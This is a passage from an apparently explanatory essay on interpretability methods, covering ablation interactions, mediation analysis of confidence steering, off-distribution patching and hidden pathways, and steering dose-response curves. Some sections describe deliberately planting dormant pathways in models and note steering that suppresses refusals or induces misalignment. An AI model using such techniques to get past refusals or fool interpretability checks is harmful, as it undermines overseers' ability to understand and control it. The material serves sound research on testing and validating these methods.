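The cross-interaction can have either sign. In the later-year task, removing the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.37, and removing the third lowers it by 0.52. Removing both lowers it by 1.11, about 0.22 more than the sum, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. The reverse happens with heads that work in a chain. In the Mary and John circuit, removing induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6 has effects of 1.08 and 1.21 separately but only about 1.79 together, since removing the earlier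 head takes away some of what the later one passes on.

With more components, there are also interactions among groups of three or more. Including pairs, n components have 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms, a number that grows as fast as the number of subsets in a completeness test. A list of single-head scores cannot contain these interactions, whichever measure produced the scores.

The effects of removing two parts of a model separately can add up to far more than the effect of removing both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since removing only them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the output towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08.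 A faithfulness score measures the effect of these heads only when the circuit is intact, because it compares the whole model with one in which the circuit still works.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. Their results support this for single components. After the two ordinary runs, noising and denoising take one extra run each, and a large gap between the two results suggests that the component's share depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Finding out which other components are involved takes much more work. For GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could use the roles that Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand, but few other models have been analyzed in this way.

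### Steering confidence

Even when experiments agree, the shares within one analysis can fail to add up. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer a question or abstain. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the figures below are from its preprint.

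The study had four phases. In the first, models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options each. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, adjusted to roughly match how often the model was right. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the third, the researchers used steering, and in the fourth, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold.

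An important strength of the second phase is that Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before the models had the option to abstain. In GPT-4o, this earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia or any single measure of the question's wording and topic. In Gemma 3 27B, a 0.1 rise in confidence went with a 43% fall in the odds of abstaining. These are still correlations, which is why the third phase matters.

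For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and computed a margin for each by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer. To get a steering direction, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over 25 questions with high margins and subtracted the average over 25 with low margins. The two groups had a similar mix of answers 1 to 4, so the direction was unlikely to represent a particular option. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions by adding or subtracting the direction at one layer at a time.

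Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering, compared with about 28% without steering. The effect increased steadily with steering strength, on questions that were not used to build the direction. This is good evidence that the direction influences abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The high-margin questions differed from the low-margin ones in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27) as well as in confidence in the answer (0.64 against 0.29), so the direction may partly capture a readiness to abstain.

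Kumaran and colleagues then asked how the steering worked, and proposed two mediators. The confidence shift is the change in the margin compared with the same question without steering. The policy shift is a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. To estimate it, they fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention for the unsteered runs and another for the steered runs, and took the difference between the curves at the confidence observed in each run. They then fitted two regressions:

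log-odds of abstaining = c × steering

log-odds of abstaining = c′ × steering + b₁ × confidence shift + b₂ × policy shift

The first regression gives the total effect, c, and the second gives the direct effect, c′. The indirect effect through each mediator is its b coefficient times how much one unit of steering changes that mediator.

| Part | Estimate | Relative to the total of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|
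| Through the confidence shift | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct effect | −0.32 | 39% |
| Sum of the parts | −1.09 | about 132% |

The paper reports that the two mediators together account for 93.3% of the total effect. The direct effect is nearly six times the 6.7% that this figure seems to leave.

### Why the parts exceed the total

The mismatch comes from comparing coefficients across two regressions on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is log[p / (1 − p)], and averaging over different kinds of question distorts it. Suppose that half the questions are hard and half are easy, and that steering has the same effect on the log-odds for both:

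| Questions | Abstain without steering | Abstain with steering | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 50% | −2.20 |
| Easy | 50% | 10% | −2.20 |
| All | 70% | 30% | −1.69 |

The coefficient for steering is −2.20 in a regression that controls for the type of question and −1.69 in one that doesn't, although both use the same data and there is no mediator. The change is 40 percentage points in every row.

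Adding the two mediators has a similar result. They account for much of the variation in abstention, so the coefficients in the larger regression tend to be larger than they would be on the smaller regression's scale. The total of −0.82 comes from the smaller regression, while the three parts depend on the larger one. With ordinary linear regressions on the same data, the parts would add up to the total exactly. The extra 0.27 therefore comes from the change of scale, not from a further route through the model or an interaction effect like those in GPT-2.

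Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the log-odds scale and say that the relative contributions can still be interpreted. That is reasonable if it means comparing the three parts with each other. They make up about 50%, 20% and 29% of their sum. But 67.1% is not a share, because its numerator and denominator are on different scales.

Log-odds can be made to add up. In their study of how language models interpret sentences about groups, Ban and colleagues defined each effect as a ratio of odds, following a 2010 proposal by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt. Let O(x, m) be the odds of the outcome for input x and mediator value m. Then

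log [O(1, M(1)) / O(0, M(0))] = log [O(1, M(1)) / O(1, M(0))] + log [O(1, M(0)) / O(0, M(0))]

The left side is the total effect, and the right side is the natural indirect effect plus the direct effect. The term O(1, M(0)) cancels, just as Y(1, M(0)) does on the ordinary scale. But measuring O(1, M(0)) requires resetting the mediator, and Kumaran and colleagues set the steering strength but only recorded the mediators.

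### What the mediation figures can show

Recording a mediator does not show whether it causes the outcome, and medical trials that randomise only the drug have the same problem. If steering also changed something else in Gemma that affected both the probabilities and the choice, the regression would attribute the resulting change in choice to the confidence shift.

In this study there is a more basic difficulty, which is that the confidence shift and the choice come from the same numbers. Gemma always output its most probable token. As long as that token was one of the five options, it abstained exactly when the probability of abstaining was higher than that of every answer, or in other words when the margin was negative. Since the confidence shift is the steered margin minus the unsteered one,

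Gemma abstains when: unsteered margin + confidence shift < 0

For example, without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering lowers this margin by 0.20, to −0.08, Gemma abstains. A question that starts with a margin of 0.30 still has a margin of 0.10 after the same shift, so Gemma answers it.

Any intervention that changes whether Gemma abstains must change this margin, whatever it does inside the model. A direction that only meant "choose option 5" would also produce a large indirect effect through the confidence shift. In this respect the margin is like the complete residual stream, which is always a full mediator. The mediation analysis therefore adds little evidence that the steering works by changing confidence.

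The same equation makes it hard to interpret the direct effect of −0.32 as a separate mechanism. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it may reflect nonlinear interactions between aspects of confidence, or changes in confidence during the decision, that their model does not capture. But steering cannot change the choice without changing the output probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the regression leaves out the unsteered margin, which differs from question to question, and assumes linear relationships.

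The policy shift has a related problem, because its curves are fitted to the same abstentions it is supposed to explain. The two mediators also overlap. If steering lowers the probability of abstaining and leaves the best answer's probability unchanged, Gemma abstains less often at the same confidence, which counts as a policy shift, and the margin also rises, which counts as a confidence shift. The mediators were only weakly correlated (−0.24), but that does not make them separate mechanisms.

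Kumaran and colleagues recognised this kind of problem in the fourth phase. When GPT-4o had a threshold to follow, its confidence in the best answer during the same run correlated with abstention at −0.91, while the threshold correlated with it at only 0.11. They concluded that this confidence already reflected the decision, and used the first-phase measurements instead. The same objection applies to the confidence shift in the steering analysis, because it comes from runs in which the model could abstain.

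They checked whether question difficulty could explain the mediation result. With difficulty included, the figure for the confidence shift was 71.0%, or 70.5% when they measured difficulty by Gemma's own accuracy over repeated runs, so easy questions alone are unlikely to have produced the pattern. The check does not address the overlap between mediator and outcome, which is the same for easy and hard questions.

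A stronger test would set the mediator directly. An experimenter could find a direction that predicts the confidence measured in the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and steer Gemma at an earlier layer. Resetting the activations along that direction to their unsteered values, with the steering still in place, would give the missing output Y(1, M(0)). If abstention returned to about 28%, most of the steering effect would depend on that direction. Inserting only the steered values into an unsteered run would give the pure indirect effect. The gap between the two results would show how much of the share depends on everything else that steering changes.

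## Does a successful intervention use the model's own mechanism?

The test proposed for Gemma would reset one direction and leave everything else at its steered value. The resulting activation combines values from two runs, and Gemma might never produce that combination on ordinary text. Patching, ablation and steering can all create such off-distribution activations, which may trigger computations that the model otherwise never performs. The model can then give the answer the researcher predicted through a mechanism that plays no part in its normal behaviour.

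### Mixing two normal activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens, using activations with only two numbers. Suppose that every normal activation for some class of inputs lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. If an experimenter takes the first number from one and the second number from the other, the result is (1, 1), whose distance from the centre is

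√(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Each number is normal by itself, but the combination lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that some pair of normal activations gives an abnormal mixture in every convex region (one without dents or holes) except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one number can occur with every value of the others.

Grant and colleagues also compared edited and natural activations in language models, using three intervention methods. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they steered with the difference between two average activations (mean-difference patching) and, separately, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to patch. They measured the differences using the earth mover's distance, which is how far one cloud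 of points would have to move to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, since the rest of the network may respond to the edited activations just as it would to normal ones.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

They call the departure from natural activations divergence, and count it as harmless when it makes no difference to the computation that the researcher's claim is about. Suppose the next step in the network multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

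W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

A large edit may change nothing in the steps that follow it. Divergence from natural activations can also be harmless when a later step depends only on whether a number is positive. Lowering that number from 3 to 0.5 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a small network whose three units each output zero unless the unit's input is positive. The network outputs "A" when the units' total is positive and "B" otherwise. The example has two natural activations of each class, and the experimenter adds the mean difference between the classes to each B activation.

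| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A, so a patching experiment would have a success rate of 100%. The edit to the second B works through unit 1, which also signals A on a natural input, but the edit to the first B works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations.

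An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value and a third answer, C. After the edit to the first B, the network answers A while the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the edit, the network would not answer C at any context value below 1. An experimenter who tested only low context values would consider the edit safe.

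Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Unit 3 would mislead a researcher who took the mean difference to show how the network normally recognises A, but it would not matter to an engineer who only wanted the network to output A.

### How distributed alignment search works

DAS, which a group of mostly Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, uses training to find the direction to patch. In its simplest form it works as follows:

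1. The researcher writes down a procedure that the network might follow, with explicit variables. For the Mary and John sentences, one variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause.
2. The researcher chooses a layer and token position, and starts with an arbitrary direction v of length 1.
3. For a target sentence and a source sentence, the researcher works out what the procedure would answer on the target if the variable had its value from the source.
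4. The program runs the network on both sentences and replaces the target activation's value along v with the source's: h_new = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v.
5. The network finishes its run from h_new. Gradient descent then adjusts v to make the answer from step 3 more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many such pairs, the researcher tries the finished direction on new pairs and counts how often the network gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

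Step 4 is the same interchange Eftekharizadeh used on the planted cue. Eftekharizadeh fitted the directions to differences in the activations, whereas DAS fits them to the output the edit produces. DAS can also learn several directions at once. It usually does this through a linear map, because a sufficiently flexible map could match any network to any algorithm.

This training doesn't constrain how the network reaches the predicted answer. If that answer is easier to produce through a hidden pathway than through the network's own mechanism, gradient descent can settle on a direction that uses the hidden pathway.

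### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a case in which this happens. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third transmits the input to the output. Suppose the target input is 1, the source input is 5, and the experimenter patches along an equal mixture of the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

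Patching the third unit would have produced this same answer, but the third unit has not changed. The two inputs differ along the patched direction only because of the first unit, and the patch writes half of that difference into the second unit, which the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. Each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the layer's output. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes the order of the two names in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed little to the task. For comparison, they ran the same search on the residual stream just after that layer. A successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name, which means lowering the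 logit difference by more than 100%.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
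| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when a part with no effect of its own was removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS had found a real signal in the residual stream and an illusory one in the MLP. They expected similar illusions in most MLP layers between two communicating components, and advised researchers to search the residual stream instead and to check more than the final output.

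Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accepted in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but rejected the word "illusion". Inputs can change activations along dimensions that later weights ignore, so a correct direction may overlap with those dimensions too, and removing the overlap could weaken the direction.

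They used the toy network to argue that the test rejects even the third unit, although that unit is plainly the right answer. Removing the part of the unit's direction that cannot affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the intended change.

But this figure depends on the length of the vector, which the code that Makelov and colleagues used rescales to 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but with the rescaled vector, the patching formula in step 4 gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the loss disappears. The illusory direction now passes the test as well, because the toy network's output depends on a single direction, and removing the ignored part of any other direction leaves only that one. The toy example therefore can't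 show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, up to 768 dimensions of the MLP's activity can affect its output, so a direction can fail the rescaled test, as the MLP direction did.

Wu and colleagues also objected to the measurements. They argued that switching 4.2% of answers amounted to finding nothing, and that the logit difference can fall substantially without changing behaviour. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the logit difference, but the model still gives the right name. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed half of the difference would together switch the answer.

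A second experiment in the 2023 paper used DAS to change facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues replied that each direction DAS learned in this experiment was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work on any other. This criticism is fair for the factual experiment but not for the one on names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

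When Wu and colleagues reran the search for name order, their results matched those of Makelov and colleagues. DAS switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups interpret the MLP result differently. Wu and colleagues concluded that DAS had failed there because the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues had found that the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output separates the two name orders clearly, and much better than the part that can. On their reading, DAS had partly succeeded for the wrong reason. The best evidence for this is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so that effect cannot come from a mechanism in the layer.

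The result for the whole MLP is more ambiguous. The layer might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and patching one of them would then reveal a real signal. Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely but conceded that they had no definition of the true mechanism to check it against.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building hidden pathways into trained models, so they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. They tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model chose a verb, such as "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

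Each planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer along some direction u:

unit's output = max(0, u · x − b)

Liu and Chen set the threshold b just above the highest value that u · x reached on any of the benchmark prompts. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of them and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an intervention pushes u · x past the threshold, the unit becomes active and can push the model towards one of the answers. Every modified model had 24 such units, in one of four forms:

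- **Silent:** new units affect the output directly.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, some with nothing planted in the model. Whenever an intervention produced the intended answer in a modified model, they repeated it with the planted units switched off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the planted units rather than the model's own mechanism.

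### Distance is a poor guide

A natural way to detect such cases is to measure how far the edited activation is from normal ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest normal activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby normal activations (local-PCA distance). They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary little.

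Liu and Chen measured each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores a wrong-mechanism success higher than a genuine one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

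Their alternative examines what happens after the edit. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they recorded its range in normal runs that ended in the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared:

hidden-pathway contribution = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin

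The margin is the logit difference in favour of the edited model's answer, and negative contributions count as zero. Suppose the typical margin is 4, and clamping lowers the margin after an intervention from 3 to −1. The contribution is then (3 + 1) / 4 = 1, and the answer has switched back.

A variant first moves each layer's activity to the nearest point on a surface fitted to similar normal runs, to catch abnormal combinations of neuron activity as well as abnormal activity in single neurons. The table shows the range of average scores across models and tasks.

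| Method | Pathway visible in single neurons | Every neuron in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local-PCA distance | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Clamping each neuron | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Moving to the local surface, then clamping | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Clamping works well when the pathway drives individual neurons outside their normal range. Part of this success comes from how it was tested, since clamping a silent planted unit sets it to zero, and Liu and Chen used almost the same operation to decide which successes were genuine. The scores are also averages over separate configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions for GPT-2's pronoun task, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the same three kinds of pathway.

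The in-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping is unreliable on them. Its only high score was 0.94, for GPT-2 on the verb task, and it never exceeded 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. No method was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task, where the variant scored only 0.48.

### DAS often finds the planted pathway

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, many of its successes depended on the planted pathways. The table shows the share of successes in which those pathways supplied more than half of the margin, for the silent, hijack and distributed forms.

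| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90% to 95% | 0.2% to 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81% to 91% | 17% to 26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86% to 97% | 46% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% to 100% | 47% to 76% |

GPT-2 already has a strong signal for choosing the verb, and DAS mostly used it. DAS used in-range pathways less, with shares of 6% to 25% on the pronoun task. A high interchange intervention accuracy is weak evidence about a model's normal mechanism, because DAS can achieve it through whichever pathway is easiest to use.

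Changing the training objective can reduce the problem. On GPT-2's pronoun task, Liu and Chen added a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers. DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The penalty did not work when they also prevented DAS from using the part of the activations that carries the genuine signal. DAS still succeeded on 17–41% of examples, and at least 92% of those successes relied mainly on planted pathways.

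Grant and colleagues had earlier tried a penalty on the edited activation itself, which pulls it towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. The penalty reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, but they warned that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. The poor scores for distance in the planted models support this warning.

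### What happens in unmodified models?

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but don't show how often it does. To find out whether ordinary models have similar pathways, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to models with nothing planted and counted the successes in which clamping removed more than a typical margin. For standard interventions, including whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, these cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and almost none in Qwen2.5-7B.

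The exception was restricted DAS, in which Liu and Chen excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and one or more of the directions in which the activations vary most. On Qwen's verb task, 49 of 154 successes failed the clamping test when they excluded one of these high-variance directions, and 47 of 155 failed when they excluded four, or about 30% in each case. On the pronoun task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these failures occurred at the final token in one layer and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range.

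This result is narrow. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of the verb examples, and few researchers would exclude the best direction. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one direction excluded failed the test. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody knows the mechanism in an unmodified model. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, as they do after an ablation, and this reaction could exaggerate how much the answer depended on abnormal activity.

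The low figures for standard interventions also have limits. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The 0.8% is therefore good evidence that these interventions rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their normal range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on abnormal combinations of normal values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads or other token positions. In the two largest models, it checked only about half of the later MLP layers.

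### Tools that flag suspect patches

Nadaf (2026) describes *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The library flags a patch as off-distribution when the patched activation is far from normal ones in Mahalanobis distance. It labels a flagged patch harmless if it has little effect on the score and pernicious if it has a large effect.

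The results from planted pathways suggest that this rule would pass a patch that stays close to normal activations but works through a hidden pathway, and would wrongly label a patch pernicious if it made a large change through the model's own mechanism. A large effect cannot distinguish these two kinds of patch, because a researcher looking for a mechanism wants the patch to have a large effect. Among successful interventions in Qwen2.5-7B, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.28 to 0.50 when averaged over configurations and 0.41 to 0.58 when pooled, so flagging the most distant successes would do little to identify those that used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen did not test reward models, so the tool's error rate is unknown. Nadaf describes the feature as only a partial mitigation.

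Distance is more useful before anyone knows whether an intervention has succeeded. Across all interventions in the planted models, including those that failed to produce the intended answer, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying those in which planted pathways dominated. A tool could therefore use distance to warn that an edit is unusually large. It could also run the clamping test on every success that a researcher wants to cite as evidence of a mechanism, even when the distance is small.

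## Over what range of interventions does a result hold?

Even when an intervention works through the model's own mechanism, an experiment tests it only on certain prompts, with one or two ways of editing the activations and at a few strengths. Outside those conditions the effect may shrink, disappear or reverse. Whether this counts against the claimed mechanism depends on how wide a range of conditions an explanation has to cover.

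Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalisation is explanatory if it correctly describes how the outcome would change under at least some interventions on the cause, even if it fails under others. The changes under which it continues to hold make up its domain of invariance.

Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver could work out exactly how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The relationship would change on a hill, in a headwind or with different fuel, and it would no longer hold if someone pressed the pedal hard enough to break it. Woodward thinks it still explains the car's speed within its domain, although the engineering principles behind it apply more widely and explain more. A barometer reading predicts storms, but that relationship doesn't hold under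 any intervention on the reading, such as moving the needle, so it explains nothing about storms.

For a neural network, the range has three dimensions: the set of inputs, the kind of intervention, and its strength, or how far it moves the activation. The intervention can be ablation to zero or to an average, resampling (inserting the value from a randomly drawn input), or patching from a chosen contrasting input. Woodward can rank two generalisations when one's domain lies inside the other's. If one result covers 1,000 prompts at one strength and another covers 50 different prompts at ten strengths, neither domain contains the other, so neither result is simply more general.

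The range of inputs over which a result holds is easy to overlook because researchers usually report averages. If steering raises a behaviour by 30 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average rise is 10 points. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites evidence that steering often has little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two kinds of example well. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

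### Why strength matters

Suppose that adding a vector at strength α changes an output score by

change = α − 0.1α²

The first term is a straight line and the second is curvature.

| Strength | Straight line alone | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

At strength 0.5, curvature reduces the effect by 5% relative to a linear prediction, so an experimenter could treat the response as linear. At strength 5, the effect is half the linear prediction and at its peak. Above 10, the effect has the opposite sign, even though the direction and the network are unchanged. Curvature is also why the interactions in GPT-2 grew as activations moved further from their starting values.

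Probabilities also saturate. Raising a log-odds score from 0 to 3 increases the probability from 50% to 95%, but raising it by another 3 adds less than 5 percentage points.

A transformer also normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer reads it. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a result in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that very strong steering, combined with this rescaling, drives the logits towards a limit that does not depend on the prompt. In a simplified example, two prompts have activations (0, 1) and (0, −1). The experimenter steers both along (1, 0), and the network then rescales each result to length 1.

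| Strength | First prompt | Second prompt | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| 10 | (0.995, 0.10) | (0.995, −0.10) | 0.20 |

The steering vector has no component along the second number, yet at strength 10 it almost erases the difference between the prompts. Woodward requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the cause under study and to leave the outcome's other causes alone. Very strong steering violates this requirement because it shrinks every other signal that reaches later layers. An effect may therefore disappear at high strength because the experimenter is no longer changing just one variable.

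The output text can also become incoherent. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 of its 64 layers and had another model rate the coherence of its answers to 313 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Answers that scored above 50 passed.

| Strength | Answers that passed | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.1 |
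| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

At strength 3, one answer began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. If a researcher counts only coherent answers that show some behaviour, the count cannot exceed 20% of prompts at strength 3 or 1.3% at strength 5, whatever the direction does to the behaviour. So a low count at strength 5 would not mean that the model had returned to normal.

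### How to read a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the strength of the intervention. Its shape can suggest what is happening, but each shape has more than one possible cause.

If the direction has a graded influence on the behaviour, the curve should rise or fall steadily as the intervention gets stronger. Jalal-Kamali's clarifying questions followed this pattern, as did abstention in the study of confidence. But a general disturbance can also grow with strength, so every point on the curve needs a comparison. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots the effect of steering towards critical personas, which reduces sycophancy, against a band of results from ten random directions. In Gemma, the curve was already outside the band at a coefficient of 1,000 and was furthest from it at 2,000. In Qwen, some conditions had already degraded at 500, so a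 coefficient that is mild in one model can be destructive in another.

A flat curve may mean that the direction has no effect, that the behaviour was already at its ceiling or floor, or that every strength tested fell below a threshold. The choice of measure can also flatten a curve. Pinto cites a theoretical result that, under simplifying assumptions, a small push changes the average prediction error on the training data roughly in proportion to the square of the push's strength. The curve therefore starts flat even if steering is already making some words more likely and others less.

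In a peaked curve, the effect grows and then declines. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the intended trait usually peaked at low to moderate values, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The trait's decline is at least partly a failure to produce usable text. If an effect peaks while the text remains coherent, the decline is more likely due to curvature or an opposing response from later layers.

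A curve that changes sign may reflect a real reversal, as in the equation above, or a breakdown of the model at high strength. Pinto found such a breakdown in OLMo-2-7B. When the model worked as an agent, using tools over several turns, the effect rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to −0.005 at strength 43, after its output had lost coherence. A smooth curve fitted to these points suggested that the model needed 20.4 more units of strength as an agent than in ordinary chat to reach half the full effect, but the point where the measured effect first crossed one half suggested that it needed 3.6 fewer. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

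### What a single strength can hide

Pinto's main question was whether steering has the same effect on a model in chat as it does when the model works as an agent. Researchers had compared the two with a ratio:

ratio = effect as an agent / effect in chat

The ratio of the two responses depends on the strength of the intervention, even if both curves have the same shape and height. If the agent's curve rises earlier, the ratio is large at a strength where only the agent responds and close to 1 once both curves have levelled off. Pinto therefore measured full curves and compared their midpoints, the strengths at which the response was halfway between its two fitted extremes. Some tests induced a behaviour, and others bypassed one, for example by suppressing refusals.

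| Model and test | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
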